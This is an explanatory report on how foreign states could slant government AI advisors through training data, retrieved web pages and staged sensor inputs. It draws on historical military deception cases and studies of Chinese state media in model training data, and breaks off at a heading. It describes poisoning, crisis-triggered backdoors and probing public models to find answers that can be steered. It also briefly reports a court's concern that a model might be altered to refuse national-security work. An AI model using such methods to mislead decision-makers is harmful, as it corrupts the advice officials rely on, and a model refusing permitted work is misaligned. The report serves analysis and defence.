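# Foreign manipulation of the information behind government AI advisors

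## What government AI advisors are and where their information comes from

A government AI advisor is an AI system that officials, analysts or commanders consult for assessments, forecasts or options, whether or not it has a formal role. The term covers both a ministry chatbot that an official asks about a neighbour's navy and a military platform that ranks possible targets. Most current advisors are built around a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to questions.

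Foreign manipulation means that another state changes the information behind an AI advisor's advice so that the advice serves that state. It can do this from within its own borders, without breaking into any system, because advisors learn from text that outsiders write, look up pages that outsiders publish and take in pictures of ships that outsiders sail. Specialists call one large family of these methods data poisoning, which means deliberately placing material in a system's training data or searched sources so that it gives wrong or slanted output. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary propaganda, which works on the people who read it, whereas an official who consults a slanted advisor may never see the original material.

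### Advisors now in use

The best-documented examples are American. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department, opened GenAI.mil, a platform where its staff can use commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. The platform passed one million unique users in two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By 31 August 2026, when the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and the Grok for Government model, over 1.7 million of its more than three million staff had used the platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Three weeks later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than that nine-month total. Either the new models attracted many new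 users or the two counts measure different things.

It is hard to tell how much of this use is advice in the sense meant in this report. The department intends ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised the platform mostly for help with memos, slide decks and award packages, and that some doubted it could do much more. The department has cleared these tools only for sensitive unclassified material. The user totals are therefore a poor guide to how many people ask GenAI.mil what a rival state will do next.

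The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, has tried something closer to a true advisor. War Room (2024), the college's online journal, described an "AI-enabled strategic advisor" used in a seminar and in a wargame for twenty-three two-star generals. In the wargame, a student asked how long a mechanised infantry battalion would need to drive from a port to its objective. The advisor estimated about six hours and suggested ways to speed the move, and a Marine officer then proposed a change to the plan. The account is enthusiastic, and one of its two writers developed the system. The other, Blair Wilcox, later co-wrote a much less enthusiastic piece in *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026). It describes exercises in July 2025 with Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. In one exercise, the team stuck with a flawed machine recommendation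 after its flaws had become plain. The writers call this evidence anecdotal.

Reports of use in live operations centre on the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, confirmed in March that his staff used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to strike. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he named no systems. The Washington Post, as relayed in Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), cited unnamed people familiar with the programme who said that the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform built by Palantir, worked with Anthropic's language model Claude to generate hundreds of possible targets, give their coordinates and rank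 them. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal list of Claude's uses that also includes intelligence assessments and simulated battle scenarios. These uses make Claude an advisor. The Pentagon has been removing Claude from its systems after falling out with Anthropic over limits on the model's use.

### From the question to the answer

Suppose an official asks an advisor, "Will state X blockade its neighbour this month?" Systems differ in detail, but they usually produce an answer in the following steps.

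The software around the model first adds standing instructions and any files the official has attached. In the next step, called retrieval, it turns the question into search terms, fetches the document passages that match best and places them next to the question for the model to answer from. If the platform takes live feeds, the software may also add recent ship positions or a count of vessels in port from satellite images. The model receives all of this as one long input. It computes how likely each possible fragment of text is to come next, picks one, and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

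A compact way to write this is

$$p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid q, D, S)$$

which reads: the probability of each possible answer, given the question $q$, the retrieved documents $D$ and the sensor reports $S$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, which the developer sets before anyone uses the system. The notation helps because it shows when a manipulator has to act. He can change $D$ and $S$ up to the minute the official presses enter. He can reach $\theta$ only earlier, while the developer is still training the model. And $\theta$ holds two rather different things, what the model has absorbed about the world and how it tends to respond. Outside information therefore has four ways in.

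**Training data** is the text and other material from which a model learns before use. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, each time slightly adjusting the numbers that make it up, $\theta$, to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. Neither the developer nor the official can easily trace a statement by the finished model back to its source in the training data. For the blockade question, training supplies background on X's earlier blockades, its doctrine and its reputation for bluffing, but not this month's fleet movements, which happened after training ended. Commercial models of the kind on GenAI.mil learn partly from public text, as ExecutiveGov notes, and Hershkovitz describes the largest of these collections as only partly curated. He says routine testing may miss an attack, since a well-designed one leaves the model accurate on clean test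 data. He also concedes that attacks through the training stages "remain largely theoretical" for language models already in service, which fits poorly with his summary's claim that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability".

Retrieved documents are more recent and easier to reach. GenAI.mil draws on at least three kinds. Users can upload their own files, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). In June 2026 the Pentagon's digital and AI office, the CDAO, began moving its search tool for internal policy documents onto the platform. The third kind is the open web. The War Department (2025) announced at the launch that Gemini's answers would be "web-grounded against Google Search", presenting this as protection against hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Web search probably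 does reduce hallucination, but it also lets in material from anyone who can publish a page that the search engine ranks highly. Some service members have complained to reporters that cached search results could corrupt the platform's data. An outsider would struggle to alter the policy library but can publish as many articles as he likes about X's "routine annual exercise", much as the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites already does with its own themes.

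Live feeds and sensors matter most in systems like Maven, which takes in classified material from satellites, surveillance platforms and other sources. A rival state cannot write to these channels directly, but it controls much of what they observe, such as which ships leave harbour and which radios stay silent. After a strike, Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An intact launcher made to look wrecked might therefore drop off the next list, though no public account shows that Iran managed this.

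The last way in is through the model's learned habits of response. After the general training, developers train the model further on example answers and on human ratings of its replies. This shapes how readily it refuses, how confident it sounds, and whether it leans towards force or restraint when asked for options. The habits vary with the developer. War Room promotes its advisor as willing to advise on the use of violence where commercial models of the day would not. In one War College exercise, about a Chinese cyberattack, Donovan's first recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy the students finally wrote. Neither the students nor the model mentioned Taiwan, because nothing in the scenario or the students' papers had raised it.

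Such habits are useful to a foreign state if it can predict them. If a government's advisor is closely related to a model on public sale, X can buy access to that model, ask it the blockade question in a hundred versions and learn which facts change the answer. It is uncertain how well the results would carry over to a government edition with different instructions and documents. The clearest official concern on record about tampering with these habits involves the American supplier. In September 2026 a US appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to fear that the company might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform national-security work.

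### What a manipulator might want

A manipulator needs more than a way in, and what else he needs depends heavily on his aim. He might want an official to hold one specific false belief, the advisor's answers to favor his side in general, or officials to stop trusting an advisor that works well.

A specific false belief is the most valuable to a manipulator and the hardest to produce. Suppose X plans to start its blockade on the 20th and wants the advisor to answer "unlikely" when an official asks about it. X has to know that somebody will ask and roughly when, which sources the advisor searches and which feeds it takes, and what the official would do differently after a reassuring answer. It must also control enough of those sources to keep the true signs from outweighing the planted ones. A dozen planted articles about exercises achieve little if satellite images show crews loading mines.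 Training data is a poor route for this, because it is fixed too long before the event. The exception would be a backdoor, a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. Hershkovitz warns of dormant poisoning that a crisis could set off. X would still have to guess, perhaps a year ahead, what would appear in the input on the day.

X needs much less knowledge to create a general tilt, because it does not have to foresee any particular question. It needs to publish a lot of material over a long period on a subject about which little else has been written, so that the advisor comes to describe X's naval build-up as defensive or its claims as historically settled. X can do this through either training data or web retrieval. Human checking may not expose the tilt, because, as Hershkovitz observes, analysts and models draw on the same public resources, including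 Wikipedia. An analyst who looks up a doubtful claim may therefore find the same slant. However, X cannot know whether the tilt will ever affect a decision, and its own analysts may be using models trained on the same material.

The third aim can be achieved without access to the system. Untargeted poisoning, which degrades a model's output overall, is one method, but a rival may get the same result with far less effort by publicising a single embarrassing failure, real or invented. The rival has to know what officials already fear about their advisor and have some channel to them or to their press. If he succeeds, the advisor correctly warns of the blockade and nobody acts on the warning. Warnings about poisoning that go beyond the evidence also help the manipulator by eroding trust in the advisor, but officials who hear no warnings are easier to fool in the other two ways.

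### Has it happened?

No publicly documented case has turned up in which a foreign state changed a government's decision through that government's AI system. Hershkovitz's review has none. Its four representative cases are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in 2016; manipulation of Wikipedia and the image collection LAION; the Pravda network; and a study that altered medical data used to set doses of the drug warfarin. Only the Pravda case involves a state-level campaign, and it falls well short of showing an effect on a government decision. The official and press accounts of GenAI.mil, Maven and the War College exercises contain no such case either. These sources are not a systematic search of the public record, so a documented case may have been missed.

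A proven case would need four links: a foreign state placed or staged the material, the material shaped the advisor's answer, an official relied on that answer, and the decision would otherwise have been different. The public evidence on Pravda shows the first link and, for commercial chatbots, part of the second. The strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war, which killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, may be an example of the other three links without the first. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) relays media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings, and nobody has publicly suggested that Iran planted the outdated information. If the reports are right, bad data led to a disastrous decision through an AI-supported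 process, with no adversary involved.

The absence of a public case is weak evidence that none has occurred. For a case to become public, the targeted government would have to discover the manipulation, reconstruct what the advisor retrieved that day, work out what the official would have decided without the manipulation, and be willing to publish its findings. The state responsible would have strong reason to keep quiet.

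## How military deception and denial worked before AI

States misled each other's human advisors long before any government had AI advisors. Archives from the Second World War are open and governments have held inquiries into several later failures, so historians can sometimes trace a false signal from the person who planted it to the leader who acted on it.

In this literature, deception means causing an opponent to believe something false and act on it to their disadvantage. Denial means keeping true information from them through concealment, secrecy or blocking their intelligence collection. Large operations usually need both, because a false invasion plan will not convince an enemy who has photographs of the real one.

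### Working backwards from the action

An enemy sees something, forms a belief and then acts. A deception planner works through these steps in reverse, deciding first what the enemy should do, then what the enemy would have to believe to do it, and finally what the enemy should see.

*Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a U.S. Army field manual, defines the deception objective as the action or inaction the deceiver wants from the enemy at a given time and place, such as holding its armoured reserve away from the main attack until 36 hours after it begins. The deception target is the person with the authority to order that, and the desired perception is what he must believe to give the order. Conduits are the routes by which information reaches him, such as spies, satellites and the news media.

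Operation Bertram, the British deception before the battle of El Alamein in October 1942, shows the method on a small scale. To keep German armour in the south of the front, the British needed German commanders to expect the attack there, and not before November. So British engineers laid a dummy water pipeline southwards, at a pace that would finish it well after the real attack, and hid tanks in the north under covers that made them look like supply trucks. Field Marshal Rommel was on sick leave in Austria when the attack began, and another general was in command, so the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, is too generous in crediting Bertram with completely deceiving Rommel about where and when the attack would come.

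In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the CIA, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) set out three goals of deception: to shape the target's beliefs, to influence his actions through those beliefs, and to benefit the deceiver through those actions. They complain that people often call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first goal. For example, a commander who believes in an imaginary landing but has no troops to spare is no worse off for believing it.

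A deception can fail before the target believes it. A planted signal may never arrive, or may arrive garbled. The analyst may mistake it for a sign of something else, or understand it as intended and dismiss it. Deceivers therefore want feedback on how the target is reacting, so that they can adjust the story. But a target who notices that the enemy is watching his reactions can fake them.

### Why targets believe the story

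Daniel and Herbig distinguish deception that confuses from deception that misleads. The first kind, which they call "ambiguity-increasing" or A-type, gives the target more possibilities than he can prepare for. Before invading Sicily in 1943, the British threatened several other Mediterranean landings and twice pretended to postpone them. German officers later testified that they had been confused about both the place and the date. A confused commander tends to wait for better information or spread his forces thinly, both of which help the attacker.

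Misleading, or M-type, deception makes the target surer of one wrong answer. In 1941 Germany passed off its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise connected with invading Britain. It also exploited Stalin's expectation that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before any attack. Barton Whaley, an American researcher who studied the case in detail, wrote that this left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". Misleading a target is more useful than confusing him because he commits his forces to the wrong place, but few commanders rely entirely on one forecast. If the target hesitates, a deception meant to mislead may only confuse him.

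The oldest advice in the field is to work with what the enemy already thinks. A CIA research project of 1981 named it Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general of the American Civil War, and Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, restate it along with the project's nine other maxims. In 1862 John Magruder, badly outnumbered, marched the same troops around repeatedly in view of a Union commander who was already inclined to overestimate his enemy. Ryan and Singer find the principle at work in Ukraine's preparations for its 2024 Kursk offensive. Probability theory gives part of the reason why it helps. If $B$ is the belief the deceiver wants and $E$ is a new piece of evidence, a careful analyst would update as follows:

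$$\frac{P(B \mid E)}{P(\text{not } B \mid E)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not } B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid B)}{P(E \mid \text{not } B)}$$

The new odds on a belief equal the old odds multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. If an analyst already gives four-to-one odds that the landing will come at Calais, one planted report that he judges twice as likely if Calais is the real target raises his odds to eight to one. An analyst who starts at one to four needs four such reports, all seemingly independent, to reach four to one.

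Real analysts are even easier to deceive. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), the former CIA officer Richards Heuer draws on experimental psychology to argue that people interpret ambiguous evidence in light of what they expect, so the same report carries more weight with someone who already agrees with it. Intelligence work makes this worse because analysts form their first judgments while the evidence is unclear, and later information arrives in pieces too small to change their minds.

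Heuer also writes that people tend to judge a doubtful report either reliable or unreliable and, if they accept it, reason as though it were certain. If a conclusion depends on three independent reports all being true, and each has an 80 per cent chance, the conclusion has roughly a 51 per cent chance. An analyst who has accepted all three may still feel quite sure of it.

A deception may keep influencing people after it is exposed. In one experiment that Heuer cites, psychologists asked people to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. Even after the experimenters explained this, participants kept the opinions of their own ability that the scores had given them. Heuer infers that a double agent's reports may likewise keep shaping an intelligence service's thinking after the service learns who controls him. Most of his evidence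 comes from laboratories, and he concedes that it is hard to prove that such biases caused any particular historical misjudgment. The findings are also about people and may not apply to a machine analyst.

Heuer shows that suspecting deception more often can also fail, because deception explains untidy events neatly and almost any evidence can fit it. His example is the CIA's treatment of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected in 1964. Some CIA officers took Nosenko for a plant, and the agency confined him for about three years before concluding that he was genuine. Daniel and Herbig report a survey of ten intelligence windfalls, half of them genuine and half planted. The recipients accepted all five plants and dismissed four of the five genuine ones as too good to be true. Ten cases prove little, but they suggest that recipients often suspect the wrong documents.

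R. V. Jones, a physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the British air staff during the Second World War, observed that deception becomes harder as the victim gains more sources of information, but more convincing as the deceiver controls more of them. Writers call this Jones's dilemma, or Jones's lemma. A faked radio message is easy to send, but the deceiver must then make it match what enemy aircraft photograph and what enemy spies report, and one channel outside the deceiver's control may expose the deception. A planner at Allied headquarters wrote in a secret report of September 1944 that an enemy will not act on one source until at least one other has confirmed it.

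To estimate how often deception works, Whaley compiled more than a hundred battles and campaigns since 1914 in *Stratagem* (1969). He recorded whether the attacker had used deception and whether he had achieved surprise, and found that the two usually went together. Daniel and Herbig similarly concluded that deceptions almost always bring some advantage to those who attempt them. It is hard to know how far to trust these findings. A feint that the enemy never noticed leaves little trace in the archives, and an attacker with the time and discipline to plan a deception might have achieved surprise without it. Heuer also warns that historians write about deceptions but seldom about operations that did without them.

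More recently, Skeffington drew a random sample of 40 historical battles for *Military Deception in Focus* and found deception in 30 to 53 per cent of military operations, against earlier estimates above 80 per cent. The sample is small, and it measures how common deception was, which is not direct evidence of how well it worked. Still, Whaley himself wrote in 1969 that commanders had practised deception only intermittently, which fits Skeffington's figure better than the older ones.

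### Fortitude, 1944

In the spring of 1944 the Allies were preparing to land in Normandy and feared that German divisions near Calais would arrive before the landing force had a secure foothold. Operation Fortitude South aimed to keep those divisions where they were by convincing Hitler and his generals that any landing in Normandy would be a preliminary to a larger one at the Pas de Calais.

Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, the Allies invented most of an army group to make Germany expect the main invasion near Calais. The First US Army Group had a real and famous commander, George Patton, but its strength in south-east England consisted largely of imaginary divisions, dummy landing craft and false radio traffic. Allied aircraft bombed the Calais area heavily as well as Normandy. The most important channel was Germany's agents in Britain, practically all of whom were controlled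 by British intelligence, which wrote their reports. One of them, the Spaniard Juan Pujol, codenamed Garbo, ran a network of informants who did not exist. On 9 June, three days after the landings, he sent a long message arguing that Normandy was a diversion. The next day, the German high command cancelled the movement of reinforcements from the Calais area to Normandy.

The planners of the D-Day deception could tell how well it was working, and few deceivers since have had such good information. British codebreakers were reading German radio messages, including those in which German intelligence officers passed the double agents' reports to Berlin, so the planners could see which reports the Germans had forwarded and believed. They had also learned beforehand that Hitler already thought Calais the most likely landing site, so they were reinforcing a belief they knew he held.

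The Germans had sensible reasons for believing the story. Calais offered the shortest crossing and the most direct road to Germany, German aircraft could rarely photograph southern England, and agents the Germans had trusted for years agreed with one another. That trust was very hard to break. Heuer describes how the British once tried to discredit one of their own double agents with the Germans, hoping that the others would look better by comparison. The Germans went on believing he was loyal however blatantly he misbehaved.

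Historians disagree about how much Fortitude mattered. Daniel and Herbig credit it with holding powerful German forces around Calais for six weeks after the landings, a delay they call fatal. Mary Kathryn Barbier, in a 2007 history of the operation, argues that later writers have exaggerated its importance. Germany would have kept a strong force at Calais in any case, and Allied bombing of railways and bridges slowed every unit that did set off for Normandy. Garbo's message was also only one of several reports supporting the same conclusion when the high command changed its orders. Even Daniel and Herbig rate the deception as only about three-quarters of the way to complete misdirection, because the Germans kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. Fortitude probably prolonged a mistake the Germans had already made.

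The Allies had tried a similar deception in September 1943 and failed. In Operation Starkey, they pretended to be about to land near Boulogne, hoping to draw the German air force into battle and keep German divisions in France. The Royal Navy would not risk its battleships for a pretence, and the Allies plainly lacked the forces for a real landing. The signals reached the Germans, but the story was not plausible enough to worry them. They hardly reacted, and still moved troops out of France that year. Allied bombing in support of the operation destroyed most of the coastal town of Le Portel and killed several hundred French civilians.

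### Egypt and Israel, 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had watched both armies gather on its borders. Israeli military intelligence had interpreted the buildup on the assumption that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis called this assumption "the Concept", and it rested partly on information from a well-placed Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan. It had been a reasonable reading of Egyptian policy, but President Sadat had since decided to attack without waiting for the weapons.

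The Egyptian army could not hide its preparations to cross the Suez Canal, so it made them look routine. During 1973 it called up and released reservists many times and held repeated exercises along the canal. The final build-up took place under cover of another exercise. In the last days Egypt announced the release of some reservists, let it be known that officers could apply to go on pilgrimage, and had soldiers lounge on the bank in view of Israeli posts. Very few people knew the date of the attack, and most of the troops who crossed learned only that day that it was not an exercise.

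Repeated alarms also made warnings less credible. In May 1973, when war also looked possible, Israel partly mobilised against the advice of its intelligence chief, Eli Zeira. The mobilisation cost tens of millions of dollars and no attack came, so Zeira seemed to have been right. Heuer describes how an attacker can deliberately provoke false alarms until the defender's watch officers stop trusting the alerts. Egypt may not have intended this in May, since some evidence suggests that Sadat seriously considered attacking then and postponed it, but the effect was much the same. Analysts who watch China's exercises around Taiwan now worry that repeated alarms could have a similar effect there.

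Egypt had no equivalent of the British codebreakers, so it judged whether its deception was working mostly by what it could see across the water. Israel had not called up its reserves, and only a few hundred soldiers held the forts along the canal. That was enough, because the deception was meant to keep Israel from acting.

The analysts went wrong partly because of their method. The American intelligence community, which also failed to predict the war, later examined its own performance. According to Heuer, its analysts had compared each day's reports with the previous day's and produced assessments "in an assembly line fashion", without reviewing the whole body of evidence, so another tank column looked like only a small change. Israeli military intelligence prepared a paper on 5 October that listed many signs of an imminent offensive but still called war unlikely.

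The Israeli historian Uri Bar-Joseph argues that the deception played a secondary part in the surprise. He says Israel had ample warning, but a few senior intelligence officers held to the Concept despite it. Zeira has blamed Marwan, who he says was an Egyptian double agent. But Marwan did warn Israel the night before the attack, and Bar-Joseph and others regard him as a genuine spy. Daniel and Herbig asked in 1980 whether the Israelis would have felt just as secure without Egypt's signals of calm. That question is still open, and it arises for every deception that reinforces what the target already believes.

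### India's nuclear tests, 1998

India exploded nuclear devices at Pokhran, a site in the Rajasthan desert, on 11 and 13 May 1998. The CIA learned of the first tests when India's prime minister announced them. India needed the United States to continue doing nothing, and it relied mostly on denial.

India had learned how to hide its preparations after earlier ones were exposed. In late 1995 American satellites photographed preparations at the same site. The US ambassador, Frank Wisner, confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and the government did not go ahead. Historians still argue over how firmly Prime Minister Rao had meant to test, but if he had, the exposure delayed the test by more than two years. Indian engineers also learned from it which traces the Americans could detect.

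In 1998 Indian engineers hid their preparations for a nuclear test. Satellites in low orbit pass over a place at predictable times, so the engineers did most of their work at night and put their machinery back in the same positions by morning, which left little change between successive photographs. They buried cables and covered fresh digging, and senior scientists travelled under false names and wore army uniforms on site. Only a handful of politicians knew. Meanwhile Indian officials assured American visitors that the new government would review its nuclear policy before deciding anything.

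Indian officials probably inferred that their concealment was working in 1998 because the United States did not protest, as it had through its ambassador after discovering their nuclear test preparations in 1995. This was weak evidence, since the Americans might have been watching quietly, but India needed the silence to last only a few weeks.

The party that took office in March 1998 had openly promised to make India a nuclear-armed state. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who reviewed the failure for the CIA, criticised analysts for assuming that Indian politicians would behave as American ones would in their place, and found that the agency had too few people to examine the images it collected. A more attentive agency might have caught the preparations despite the concealment, so it is hard to say how much the concealment contributed to the failure. Seventeen years earlier, Heuer had recommended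 that analysts ask what they would expect to see if the enemy were planning an attack, and whether they could in fact see it. Asking this about Pokhran would have made an unchanged photograph much less reassuring.

### The Niger uranium documents

Before the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, several governments held reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Some of these reports came from forged letters and contracts purporting to show that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium a year. Rocco Martino, an Italian information dealer, had obtained the papers through a contact at Niger's embassy in Rome and offered them for sale.

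The reporting based on forged documents about Iraq and uranium from Niger is the standard example of circular reporting, in which one original claim returns through several channels and is mistaken for independent confirmation. Italian military intelligence sent the CIA three reports between October 2001 and March 2002 that drew on the forgeries. The CIA did not have the documents at the time, so its analysts were relying on the word of an allied service. France also told Washington that it believed Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The US Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that the French had based that assessment on the same documents, and that American officials had learned this only in March 2003.

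Suppose an analyst thinks a report of the sale is three times as likely if the sale is real than if it is not. By the formula given earlier, three independent reports should multiply his odds that the sale is real by twenty-seven, but three reports of a single forgery should multiply them only by three. He may be unable to tell which he has, because allied services protect their sources even from each other. The rule from 1944, that an enemy acts only on a story confirmed by a second source, usually obliges a deceiver to fake that source. Here friendly governments unwittingly supplied the second source.

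The forgery was quick to detect once someone examined the papers. A journalist gave copies to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002. The United States gave them to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, in February 2003, and the agency declared them false within about a month. One letter dated 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

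The State Department's intelligence bureau called the uranium claim highly dubious, and the CIA persuaded the White House to drop it from a speech in October 2002. Much as Heuer's work on discredited evidence would suggest, the claim returned the following January in President Bush's State of the Union address, which attributed it to the British government. Britain has always maintained that it had separate intelligence, and an official British review accepted this in 2004. The British government never published that intelligence, so outsiders cannot tell whether its claim was independent.

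No investigation has shown that a state was behind the forgery. The FBI concluded that the motive was money. If so, the forger needed no feedback beyond finding a buyer, and may never have intended to influence a war. The forgery's effect on policy is also uncertain. The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 based its case that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme more on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes than on uranium from Africa, and the administration would very probably have invaded without the Niger story. Exposure mostly hurt the people who had repeated the claim. In July 2003 the White House had to admit that the sentence did not belong in the president's speech, and the CIA's director, George Tenet, publicly took responsibility for letting it through.

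## Planting material in training data

A state can try to get its text into a language model's training data by publishing it where a crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, will pick it up. It does not need to find a buyer, as the man who sold the Niger papers did. Whether the text reaches the model depends on the developer's filters, and whether it changes any answer is even harder to predict.

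### From web page to model

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive that held text from more than 250 billion web pages by early 2024. They strip out menus and advertisements, delete duplicates, and reject pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written. They use the remaining text for pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers usually choose the texts themselves for post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds, so outsiders can influence a model mainly through pretraining.

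Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text gets that far. They studied comment sections, where strangers can add text to websites they do not own, and simulated the process without posting on any live site. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{extraction keeps them}) \times P(\text{filters keep the page})$$

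Of the 181,857 pages sampled, 3.4 per cent had comment sections. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and the filters kept 5.5 per cent of the pages that remained. Multiplying these rates suggests that planted comments would survive on about 0.13 per cent of pages. The filters kept only slightly more of the pages with ordinary comments, 7.2 per cent, so they were mostly removing poor pages rather than detecting planted text.

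A government that owns news sites can publish material there instead of planting it in comment sections, and professionally edited articles probably pass quality filters more often than comment pages do. State outlets also tend to be free to read, because the state pays for them, and they repeat the same official phrases across thousands of articles, which other sites then copy. Censorship removes much of the text that would contradict them. A state that runs its press as it always has, without AI in mind, is not poisoning data, because poisoning is deliberate, but the effect on a model may be similar.

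### Six studies of state media

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the most thorough test of this effect. It contains six studies, five on China.

The first study looked for Chinese state text in open training data. The team assembled about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Most were newspaper articles that followed a government script, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. The team compared these with nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training collection built from Common Crawl, and counted a match when two documents shared enough five-word sequences. About 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from about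 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most of the state's wording had therefore reached the collection through other people's pages, so a developer could not remove it by blocking a list of official websites. The team's most quoted comparison is that matching documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one, but this compares copied text on any site with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the team searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio was lower but still large, at 12 to one.

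Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the second study tested indirectly whether it included the state articles. The team took 1,000 20-word phrases typical of those articles, gave commercial models the first half of each and checked whether they completed it almost exactly. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as for 1,000 phrases typical of the wider Chinese web. The models therefore very likely trained on such text, but the test does not show that it affected the opinions they express.

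The third study did change the training text, giving Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), more pretraining on Chinese documents. One version received scripted news, another received unscripted but still state-controlled news on similar subjects, and a third received general Chinese web text. All then went through the same English-language instruction training. GPT-4o rated the Chinese answers about China from a model trained on 6,400 scripted articles as more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two kinds of text also raised favourability, but less. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

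This experiment is the paper's strongest causal evidence because the researchers controlled the text and could compare the results. It is weaker evidence about commercial models because Llama 2 had learned from very little Chinese, so a few thousand articles were a large addition. They also came near the end of its training, when new text tends to have the strongest effect. The researchers call the result a plausible mechanism and do not claim to have reproduced commercial training.

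In the fourth study, the team put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared translated pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 per cent of the time, but only 52.8 per cent, roughly chance, when the question was not about China. The team then used models as judges to cover more systems, and the figure was 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84 per cent for the larger GPT-4o, 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. Several models' answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when the questions were asked in Chinese.

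The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern. The sixth extended the comparison to 37 countries that each hold at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers about its rulers were in the local language compared with English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

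Waight and colleagues note that the 37-country result is a correlation. The fourth and fifth studies are experiments, but they vary the language of the question. They show that asking in Chinese changes the answer, but they don't show that state media is the reason. Chinese speakers who write without an official script may also be kinder to China than English speakers are, and developers may put less post-training into Chinese. Waight and colleagues accept that each study alone has other possible explanations, and argue that state control of the media fits all six best. That seems right, but it remains unknown how much of the gap comes from state media and how much from other differences between the two languages.

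By the time the paper appeared, developers had retired most of the models it tested, so the team repeated the work on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they report that the findings held. But some comparisons between old and new models are unreliable. According to the project's page *Memorization Evidence*, newer models complete more of the state phrases, but the team told only the newer ones to continue the text without comment. In the repeat of the 37-country study, according to *Cross-National Audit*, the team left out questions that a model refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent, so their results cover different sets of questions. The team clearly improved the method by having a panel of six models from several companies judge most of the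 new answers. In the original, a model from the same company judged each company's answers.

Nearly all of this work uses English answers as the baseline, which is its most important limit for a foreign official. The audits can show that Chinese answers are more favourable to Beijing than English ones, but not whether the English answers are slanted as well. In the Llama experiment, the effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share its characters, though the authors note that the extra training affected English too. An American planner who asks in English probably gets the least affected answers, while an analyst who asks in Chinese to get closer to the source may get the most affected ones.

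### Who still lets the crawlers in

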